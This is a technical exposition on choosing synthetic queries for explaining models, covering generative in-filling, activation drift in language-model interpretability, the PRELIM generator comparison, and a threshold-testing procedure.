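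If the real data form two separate groups, a VAE will normally also produce some inputs in the gap between them. Its decoder is usually continuous, so it turns the unbroken bell curve into an unbroken set of inputs. Training can make inputs in the gap rare but can't eliminate them.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator and a second network trained to distinguish its output from real data. The generator is trained to produce output that the second network classifies as real. To use a GAN with LIME, an analyst could find the random numbers from which the generator reproduces the image x₀ and vary them slightly, which gives complete images instead of ones with grey patches. However, the generator may not be able to reproduce x₀ exactly, and the explanation is then about a slightly different image. GANs can also collapse, producing only a few kinds of output. Amigo and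 colleagues saw this in the GAN they used to make their near-digits when they set the target distance from the data to about 0.3 or higher.

For text, a language model can fill in the words that LIME deletes. Deleting "cold" from the review "The soup was cold and the waiter was rude" leaves an ungrammatical sentence, which a language model might repair with "awful" or "salty". But the model fills the gap with negative words because the rest of the review is negative. If the network being explained predicts the reviewer's star rating, its output will hardly change, and "cold" will seem not to matter. Qiu and colleagues make a related objection to using generative models to paint over the hidden parts of images. This replaces a feature with invented content instead of removing it, so it is questionable whether the explanation is reasonable. They add that a picture can look plausible without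 belonging to the real distribution, and that generating it takes a lot of computing time.

The statistical task is also hard, because filling gaps realistically requires knowing the distribution of the missing features given the remaining ones. Sarpong and Commey list having to estimate this distribution in many dimensions as a drawback of staying on the manifold. Even 20 features can be split into present and missing ones in over a million ways.

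Each of these substitutes is a model that can be wrong, and a bad generator is harder to notice than a bad distance threshold because its output looks good. The analyst can test a substitute on inputs already known to be near the training data or far from it. For digits, it should accept images in which a stroke has moved and reject images with added speckle.

### Unnatural states inside language models

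Researchers who study the inner workings of language models face the same problem one level down. They change the hidden activations (the numbers that a layer passes on) while the model is running, and record what happens to the output. The changed state is in effect a query, and the states that arise from ordinary prompts take the place of training data. Four techniques are common:

- Activation patching copies part of the hidden state from one prompt's run into another's.
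- Steering adds a fixed vector, often the difference between the average states for two kinds of prompt.
- A sparse autoencoder replaces the state with a reconstruction built from a small number of learned features.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which directions in the hidden state carry a variable, such as singular or plural, and swaps the values along them between prompts.

Grant and colleagues prove that patching can easily produce states outside the natural region. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from the state (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is 1.41r from the centre. Among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes always contains the patched states. Drawing ages and working lives separately causes the same problem, since combining A's age with G's career gives a 22-year-old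 with 34 years in work.

They then measured the drift in practice, mostly in Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model, by comparing natural states with those produced by steering vectors, sparse autoencoders and DAS. In every case, the altered states differed from natural ones more than natural states differed from each other.

Newer work agrees that the drift occurs but not on how large it is. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that steering with a random vector almost surely moves activations off the natural manifold, and extends the result to vectors made from differences of averages. This finding is weaker than it sounds because prompts consist of discrete tokens. The states they can produce are therefore separate points, and almost any nudge will miss them all, but the theorem doesn't establish by how much.

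In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), the natural states lay along a curve. Steering in a straight line left the curve and gave predictions far from the intended ones, while steering along the curve stayed much closer to them. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trains a diffusion model, which generates samples by removing noise step by step, on the activations. The method treats a steered state as partly noisy and removes the noise. In an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama, this gave more fluent text at the same steering strength.

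*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) provides a counter-example. It altered the activations of Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google. The cosine similarity between altered and original states stayed above 0.99, and their lengths differed by no more than 10%. The paper counts both as within natural variation, which is convincing for the lengths. However, 90% of natural pairs had cosine similarities between 0.997 and 1.000, so a value just above 0.99 would be outside that range, at an angle of 8 degrees instead of the usual 4 or less.

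### Whether closeness is enough

Drift isn't always harmful. A change in the null space has no effect on the next layer. Grant and colleagues call a change "pernicious" when it activates a part of the network that natural inputs never use. They construct a small circuit in which one unit is inactive for all four natural states. Adding the vector for the average difference between the two classes activates that unit in one case, and the unit alone flips the decision. A researcher would see the expected answer and wrongly conclude that the vector shows how the circuit normally works.

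In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether distance can detect such cases in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The two tasks were choosing the verb after phrases like "The keys near the cabinet" and choosing "he" or "she" after phrases like "The king from Paris said that".

1. They planted hidden pathways of 24 units in each model. Every unit had an activation threshold above anything it reached on the test prompts, so the models' normal answers stayed the same.
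2. They altered hidden states in several ways, including patching, steering and DAS, about 1.4 million times in all. An alteration succeeded if the model gave the other answer.
3. They switched the planted units off and ran each success again. If the answer changed back, the success had depended on the planted pathway.
4. They checked how well various scores picked out these false successes, using the AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher score than a genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

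One score was the distance from the altered state to the nearest natural state. Another was the paper's own range test, which reruns the model while holding every later unit within the range it shows in natural runs that give the same answer, and measures how much of the decision disappears. The table gives results for the pronoun task. "In-range" pathways spread their effect over 128 existing units and keep each unit within its normal range, so only the combination of values is unnatural.

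| Model | Distance, silent units | Range test, silent units | Distance, in-range | Range test, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.36 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.39 |

Nearest-neighbour distance did worse than chance in every row, so the false successes were usually closer to natural states than the genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the decision, while a genuine success often requires a larger one. On the verb task, the distance score did somewhat better for some models but never exceeded 0.62.

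The range test's good results with silent units are weaker evidence than they seem, because holding a normally silent unit at zero is almost the same operation as switching it off, which is how Liu and Chen defined a false success. They regard the in-range pathways as the real test, and the range test mostly failed on them. Projecting the later activity onto nearby natural states beforehand raised the score to 0.85 for Pythia-1.4B but left it at 0.48 for Qwen.

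Planted pathways show what a detector can miss, but they don't measure how common the problem is. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes from standard techniques depended on units outside their natural range. The exception was a restricted form of DAS that was barred from using the most obvious directions. In one setting, 49 of its 154 successes on the verb task in Qwen depended on out-of-range units. But the same check caught at most 2.6% of false successes through in-range pathways, so a low rate can't rule those out.

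Both tasks are narrow, and an altered hidden state differs from a synthetic input, whose activations the network computes in the normal way. Still, the result suggests that a network can process a query close to the data in a way it seldom uses on real inputs. An analyst with access to the network's internals could record the range of each hidden unit on the training data and look for accepted queries that push units outside those ranges. This check uses the network under study, but it isn't circular, because it tests how the network behaves and not whether the input is realistic.

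## What experiments show, and what staying near the data costs

The broadest comparison, by Arzamasov and colleagues, varies the generator. It does not isolate the effect of a distance threshold on a surrogate, which would require varying τ and holding everything else fixed. Their framework, PRELIM, lets a user swap one generator for another, and they ran it on 30 datasets. They mainly wanted to learn accurate trees and rules from few examples, but they also measured fidelity.

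### The PRELIM comparison

Each run has five steps:

1. Draw a training set of N = 100 or N = 400 rows from a dataset and keep the rest for testing.
2. Train a labelling model on these rows. This is either a random forest or boosted trees, a sequence of small trees in which each one corrects the errors of those before it.
3. Fit the generator to the same rows. For most generators, draw enough synthetic samples to bring the total to 100,000 rows, and let the labelling model label them.
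4. Grow a decision tree on the recorded and synthetic rows together.
5. Measure the tree's accuracy and fidelity on the test rows, and compare it with a tree grown on the N recorded rows alone.

With 25 splits per dataset, there were 750 runs for each combination of generator, labelling model and N. Unlike in TREPAN, the recorded rows keep their recorded labels, but 100 rows among 100,000 have little influence on the tree.

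Arzamasov and colleagues grew three kinds of tree. The first had at most eight leaves. In the second, cross-validation chose the number of leaves, and the tree grown with synthetic data could not have more leaves than the one grown without. The third was almost unrestricted, and nearly every generator raised its accuracy. The table shows the results for the two size-controlled kinds at N = 400.

| Generator | How it invents a query | Compared with no synthetic data |
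|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Draws each feature evenly between its lowest and highest recorded value | Tended to be worse |
| Independent bell curves | Draws each feature from its own bell curve | Tended to be worse |
| Independent kernel density | Smooths each feature's recorded values and draws from each separately, as TREPAN does by default | Tended to be worse |
| Forest rules | Draws evenly from the region that each rule of a random forest covers, with more draws for rules that cover more training rows | Tended to be worse |
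| ADASYN | Works like SMOTE, but draws more around real points in sparse areas | Tended to be worse |
| ALPA | Draws between nearby training points that the model puts in different classes | Tended to be worse |
| Joint kernel density | Picks a training row and adds bell-shaped noise to all its features | Better |
| Ball sampling | Draws evenly from a ball around a training point, in the manner of ANN-DT | Better |
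| MUNGE | Picks a training row and changes about half its features, by amounts that depend on the distance to its nearest neighbour | Better |
| SMOTE | Draws between a training point and one of its five nearest neighbours | Better |

Gaussian mixtures, which Bastani and colleagues used, appear in neither group. Of the four generators that helped, only ball sampling had previously been proposed for extracting rules. Most earlier papers had tested their methods on fewer than seven datasets, and some had extracted models with hundreds of rules, where a gain in accuracy is of little use to someone who wants to read the rules.

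All four successful generators start from a real row and move it a limited distance, so their queries keep most of the relationships between features. Joint kernel density adds noise with a width of at most 0.9/N^(1/5) standard deviations per feature, or 0.36 for 100 rows. The root-mean-square difference between two random rows is √2 standard deviations per feature. If the width is the standard deviation of the noise, then with 100 rows a query is typically at most about a quarter as far from its starting row as two random rows are from each other, regardless of the number of features.

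The forest rules probably fail because each one tests only some of the features. A rule with four tests restricts at most four of the 20 features, and the rest vary as freely as under uniform sampling.

ADASYN's poor results suggest that staying close to the data isn't enough by itself. Arzamasov and colleagues used SMOTE and ADASYN as generators by treating the real rows as a small class and uniformly scattered points as a large one. Both methods then create queries between neighbouring real rows, but ADASYN creates more around real rows with many scattered points nearby, and these rows are mostly isolated. A filter applied to uniform draws has the same bias toward isolated rows.

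### How large and how certain the gains are

The next table counts the runs in which joint kernel density made the tree more accurate, made no difference, or made it less accurate.

| Labelling model | N | Up to eight leaves: wins / draws / losses | Tuned size: wins / draws / losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 100 | 570 / 17 / 161 | 464 / 104 / 180 |
| Boosted trees | 400 | 527 / 4 / 219 | 460 / 90 / 200 |
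| Random forest | 100 | 578 / 6 / 164 | 483 / 78 / 187 |
| Random forest | 400 | 540 / 1 / 209 | 479 / 64 / 207 |

Even the best generator for small trees lost 21% to 29% of runs with eight leaves. On average, it closed 17% to 41% of the accuracy gap between the ordinary tree and the labelling model. These counts are also less certain than 750 runs would suggest, because the runs come from only 30 datasets. Some of the datasets have fewer than 10,000 rows, so the 25 training sets of 400 rows drawn from each must overlap.

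The same four generators helped with two other kinds of model. One was a list of up to eight if-then rules, for which joint kernel density won between 65% and 80% of runs. The other was a single rule that picks out a group with an unusual share of one class. Its score is the share of cases it covers times the difference between the class's frequency in the group and overall. If a rule covers 20% of applicants, and the bank approves 80% of that group and 50% of all applicants, the rule scores 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%. With 400 rows, joint kernel density raised the average score from 8.9% to 9.1%.

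In a separate test, the experimenters hid the recorded labels of some real rows in the dataset and had the labelling model label them instead. This gave at most 9,900 extra rows, compared with up to 99,900 synthetic ones, but the resulting models tended to be even more accurate than those from joint kernel density. An analyst who has unlabelled applications therefore has reason to query the network with those before generating synthetic ones.

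The baseline tree, which used no synthetic data, was trained on recorded labels and not on the labelling model's outputs. Some of the gain in fidelity over this baseline may therefore come from those outputs rather than from the positions of the queries. Comparisons between generators don't have this problem, because the training data for all of those trees included the model's labels.

### What the comparison leaves open

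PRELIM did not test a rejection threshold. The closest equivalent was ball sampling, but its radius always followed the same rule, so the results don't show what a tighter or looser limit would do. The four successful generators differ from the others in how they distribute queries as well as in how far those queries fall from the training data.

In their experiments, Arzamasov and colleagues used only numerical features with at least 20 distinct values and removed rows with missing values. The resulting datasets had between 4 and 178 features.

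For explaining neural networks, the choice of labelling models matters most. Beyond the range of its training data, a forest repeats the output of its outermost leaves, while a ReLU network's scores can keep rising. Distant queries might therefore do more harm with a network than they did with the forests. But a forest is easier for the surrogate to copy near the data, because both use the same kind of axis-parallel tests. The generators might rank the same way for networks, but the gains would probably differ in size.

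In *Deep Learning-Accelerated Surrogate Optimization for High-Dimensional Well Control in Stress-Sensitive Reservoirs* (2026), the neural network is the surrogate rather than the model being queried. It is trained on the outputs of a slow simulator of an underground reservoir, and an optimiser then uses it to search for good ways of operating the wells. Of four ways to sample training queries, the two that stayed mostly or fully within the range of plans the optimiser would encounter gave final errors below 5%. The two that often or partly strayed outside it gave errors above 5%. The better methods also produced more varied plans, so realism may not explain the whole difference. A simulator is also built to follow physical laws under unusual conditions, unlike a trained network.

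### Evidence from other kinds of explanation

Frye and colleagues tested Shapley values on a problem where the right answer is known. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, every feature was a noisy reading of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the remaining 1%, the outliers, the first five features followed the opposite value from the other 15. An isolation forest, a tree-based detector, learned to identify every outlier. A correct explanation of why it flagged an outlier should give the five largest Shapley values to the first five features.

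Off-manifold Shapley values failed this test for a quarter of outliers when noise was minimal, and for two thirds when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.15. On-manifold values had a far lower error rate throughout. The off-manifold method takes its replacement values from a data point that has the opposite hidden value about half the time. The combination then looks like an outlier and triggers the detector.

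This is close to the worst case for off-manifold queries, because the model's whole task is to detect broken correlations. A loan network's output might change much less on such queries. Frye and colleagues had also designed the data, so they could sample from the true distribution for the on-manifold method, an advantage that analysts lack.

Permutation importance, another common method, measures how much a model's accuracy falls when the analyst shuffles one column of the data. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou object that shuffling forces the model to extrapolate. Frye and colleagues cite earlier work on this problem by Hooker and Mentch (2019). If the bank shuffles years in work among its eight applicants, on average 28% of the shuffled rows describe someone who started work before 16. A fall in accuracy may then partly reflect how the network handles impossible work histories. But if the network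 ignores years in work, its outputs don't change and the method correctly gives that feature no importance.

The evidence on LIME is weaker. Rahnama and Boström showed that its samples differ from real data and tested whether larger differences go with lower fidelity. They defined fidelity as 1/(1 + |f − g|), where f is the model's score and g is the surrogate's, so a gap of 0.25 gives a fidelity of 0.8. Fidelity was low for text and lower for images. It fell as the difference grew, but only "in certain cases". Their measure of the difference also rises steeply with the number of samples, from 5.6 at 20 samples to 87 at 500 for text, so comparing different sample sizes doesn't separate the effect of sample size from the effect of distance from real data. Only the image experiment used a neural network; the text experiment used a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier.

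### The choice of test inputs

PRELIM measured fidelity on held-out real rows, which favours generators that imitate real rows. Let Q be the distribution of test inputs and D_Q(S) the rate at which surrogate S disagrees with the network on them. Suppose the fitting algorithm always finds the best tree of the permitted size and has unlimited queries. If the queries come from Q, it finds the tree S_Q with the lowest possible D_Q. Queries from any other generator G lead to some tree S_G of the same size, so

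D_Q(S_Q) ≤ D_Q(S_G).

Establishing this doesn't require an experiment. Uniform queries would have the same advantage if the test inputs were uniform. In the earlier one-split example, tree S1 does better than S2 on the realistic queries but scores 56% on the distant ones, compared with 89% for S2.

The experiments are still informative, because real generators have to learn Q from a small sample. It was not obvious that 100 rows would be enough to produce useful queries, or that sampling each feature separately would do worse than using no synthetic queries. Real test rows are also the right choice if the explanation is meant for real customers. But doing better on those rows is not independent evidence that the surrogate describes the network better in general.

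*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* notes various alternatives between complete fidelity over the whole feature space and fidelity on a finite set of points. Complete fidelity is achievable for forests and boosted trees. The survey cites Vidal and Schiffer (2020), who showed how to turn such a model into a single tree of minimal size with exactly the same outputs. Because the outputs match on every input, the choice of test inputs cannot favour one generator, but even the smallest such tree may be too large to read. Even deciding whether a given tree matches a given ensemble is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

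Testing a surrogate on the queries that passed the filter is worse than testing it on real rows. In the example, S1 agrees with the network on 59.5% of the 1,000 queries. If a filter removes 801 of the 900 distant queries and five of the 100 realistic ones, S1's fidelity on the remaining 194 is about 75%. The filter has made the test easier without changing the tree. Someone who compared several values of τ this way would tend to prefer the strictest.

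### Losing the decision boundary

A strict filter can leave a gap where the network changes its decision. Suppose the bank's network approves everyone aged 33 or older. At τ = 0.05, the disc around C covers ages 28 to 32 and the disc around D covers 34 to 38, so no accepted query has an age between 32 and 34. A tree can put its cutoff anywhere in that gap and agree with the network on every accepted query.

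Gaps in the synthetic queries may have little effect on overall fidelity, because the real data often has the same gaps. But they matter to a refused applicant who asks what would have led to approval, because the answer depends on where the network's decision boundary is.

ALPA is a method that concentrates queries near the boundary while keeping them between training points. *Active learning-based pedagogical rule extraction* (2015) introduced it and applied it to neural networks, support vector machines and random forests. Arzamasov and colleagues describe its generator as follows:

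1. Take the training points on which the model's predictions are least certain. PRELIM used a fifth of the training set.
2. For each one, find the nearest training point that the model puts in a different class.
3. Sort these pairs by distance, shortest first.
4. Generate a new point on the line between the two members of each pair.
5. Repeat step 4 until there are enough new points.

In the bank's table, C is the oldest applicant the network refuses and D is the youngest it approves. They are 0.212 apart, and their midpoint is a 33-year-old with 11 years in work. The network's decision changes at age 33. Any point on the line between two training points is within half the line's length of the nearer one, so every query between C and D is at most 0.106 from the nearest training point and would pass a filter at τ = 0.16. This guarantee is weaker when the two points are farther apart, and if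 the data follow a curve, the line between two points can leave that curve.

The 2015 paper reports significantly better accuracy and fidelity for ALPA than for traditional rule learners on 25 datasets. In PRELIM, ALPA's generator tended to do worse than using no synthetic data at N = 400. Part of the disagreement comes from tree size, which the 2015 experiments did not restrict. PRELIM also limited ALPA to 2.5 new points per training row, or 1,000 at N = 400, while joint kernel density added 99,600. ALPA's poor result there is therefore weak evidence against querying the boundary.

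Boundary queries can still distort a small tree, for the same reason that distant queries can. If half of all queries are close to the boundary, the fitting algorithm will lower agreement elsewhere by one percentage point whenever that raises agreement near the boundary by more than one point. An analyst can limit this distortion by adding a modest number of boundary queries to a larger set that follows the data, or by giving the boundary queries less weight.

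Other methods also choose queries based on the model's answers. Martens, Baesens and Van Gestel (2009) used active learning to extract rules from support vector machines. Saadallah and Morik (2020), in *Active Sampling for Learning Interpretable Surrogate Machine Learning Models*, build the training set for a decision tree step by step, using the predictions so far to choose what to query next. With either approach, an analyst could apply a distance limit to each proposed query.

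### Losing rare cases

Staying near the data leaves few queries where data are sparse, and a filter that requires k neighbours can remove every query around a group with fewer than k members. The small tree then represents such a group even less well. Barnaghi (2024) observes that existing rule-extraction methods sacrifice performance on the rarer class to maximise overall performance, although the rarer class is often the one of interest. His alternative extracts rules for chosen subgroups, so that the majority doesn't determine them.

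In one of PRELIM's datasets, 2% of the rows are company bankruptcies. Random training sets of 100 rows contain two bankruptcies on average, and about 13% of the sets contain none. A generator that starts from the training rows can't be expected to produce realistic bankruptcies when those rows include none. Uniform sampling would still reach the region where bankruptcies lie, but the labelling model would have had no bankruptcies in its training data.

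Like coverage, overall fidelity hardly changes when a small group is lost, so fidelity for that group needs to be measured separately. If late starters are 1% of applicants, a random test set of 500 would include about five of them, which is too few for a useful estimate. The analyst needs to collect more test cases from the group or say that the surrogate's fidelity for it is unknown.

### Losing sight of changed conditions

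Queries close to the data reveal little about how the network will respond when the data change. Two rules considered earlier, "approve from age 33" and "approve from 11 years in work", give the same decisions for all eight recorded applicants. To find out which rule the network follows, an analyst needs queries for which the rules give different decisions, such as an older applicant with little work experience. Such queries break the usual connection between age and years in work.

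The rules agree on 26 of the 56 invented pairs of recorded age and working life, and disagree on the other 30. The table shows how many of each the nearest-neighbour filter accepts.

| τ | Rules agree (of 26) | Rules disagree (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 18 | 7 |
| 0.22 | 22 | 14 |
| 0.25 | 25 | 17 |
| 0.47 | 26 | 28 |

At τ = 0.25, the filter rejects 13 of the 30 pairs that can distinguish the rules, and only one of the pairs that can't. Five of those 13 describe possible careers. The filter makes the two rules harder to tell apart, but not impossible, because some useful queries remain, such as a 30-year-old with 12 years in work. A stricter filter or a tighter link between the features would make it harder still.

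Two networks can differ even when they agree on almost all the data. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000, then adjusted a copy to reduce its dependence on sex. The two networks gave identical predictions for 98.5% of the data, but the off-manifold Shapley value for sex fell to zero in the adjusted copy. On-manifold values explained both networks similarly.

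Frye and colleagues treat this as a fault of off-manifold explanations because a developer could use the same technique to hide a bias, which is a serious risk for an auditor. But the two networks compute different functions, and the difference could matter if the relationship between sex and the other features changed. A surrogate fitted only to realistic queries would be trained on nearly the same labels for either network, so it would hardly reveal the difference. The on-manifold explanation therefore seems more useful for detecting discrimination among current applicants, but not for predicting what the network will do in a new market.

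### A test that varies the threshold

An analyst can measure these gains and losses for a particular network by changing τ alone:

1. Set aside test data before fitting the generator or the filter. Keep a second set of real inputs for calibrating distances and a third for choosing τ.
2. Fix the generator, the distance metric, the weighting of queries and the maximum size of the surrogate. Eight leaves would match PRELIM's small trees.
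3. Choose values of τ that accept, say, 50%, 80%, 95% and 99% of the calibration points, and include a run with no filter. Thresholds chosen in this way have the same meaning for every dataset and metric.
4. At each τ, draw candidates until the same number has passed. Otherwise a stricter filter would also mean fewer queries, and the two effects would be impossible to separate.
5. Fit a surrogate to the accepted queries. As baselines, fit one to the recorded inputs alone, using the network's labels, and one to unlabelled real inputs if there are any.
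6. Measure fidelity separately on real, boundary and shifted inputs. None of these test sets should pass through the filter.
7. Repeat the whole procedure with different splits of the data, and report how often each τ beats the unfiltered run as well as the average difference.

For the real inputs, which are the held-out records, the analyst should report fidelity and the number of cases for each class and each important group. With 400 test inputs and a fidelity of 90%, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points, so smaller differences between two values of τ may be noise. Comparing the surrogates on the same inputs reduces that noise.

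To build the boundary set, the analyst can take pairs of held-out inputs that are close together but get different decisions from the network, and repeatedly halve the line between them to find where the decision changes. The test points go a fixed distance to either side of that point. This distance needs to be reported because it strongly affects the score. Suppose the network's cutoff is age 33, the surrogate's is 34, and applicants' ages are spread evenly from 20 to 60. The surrogate's fidelity is 97.5% on all applicants, 90% on those within five years of the network's cutoff, and 50% on those within one year of it.

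Shifted inputs should reflect a change that someone expects or worries about. The bank could use applications from a later year, another country or a new product. If it has no such applications, it can edit real records in specified ways, such as adding a digit to the years of employment to imitate typing errors. Agreement between the surrogate and the network should be reported separately for each kind of change, since it may be high for one and low for another.

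The analyst can then use the third set from step 1 to choose a τ that suits the explanation's purpose, and report the final figures on the untouched test data. If a looser threshold lowers fidelity by half a point on real inputs but raises it by ten on the shifted ones, a bank that plans to expand should probably use it. If fidelity on real inputs is the same at every τ, the filter isn't improving the explanation of current decisions, and the analyst can leave it out.
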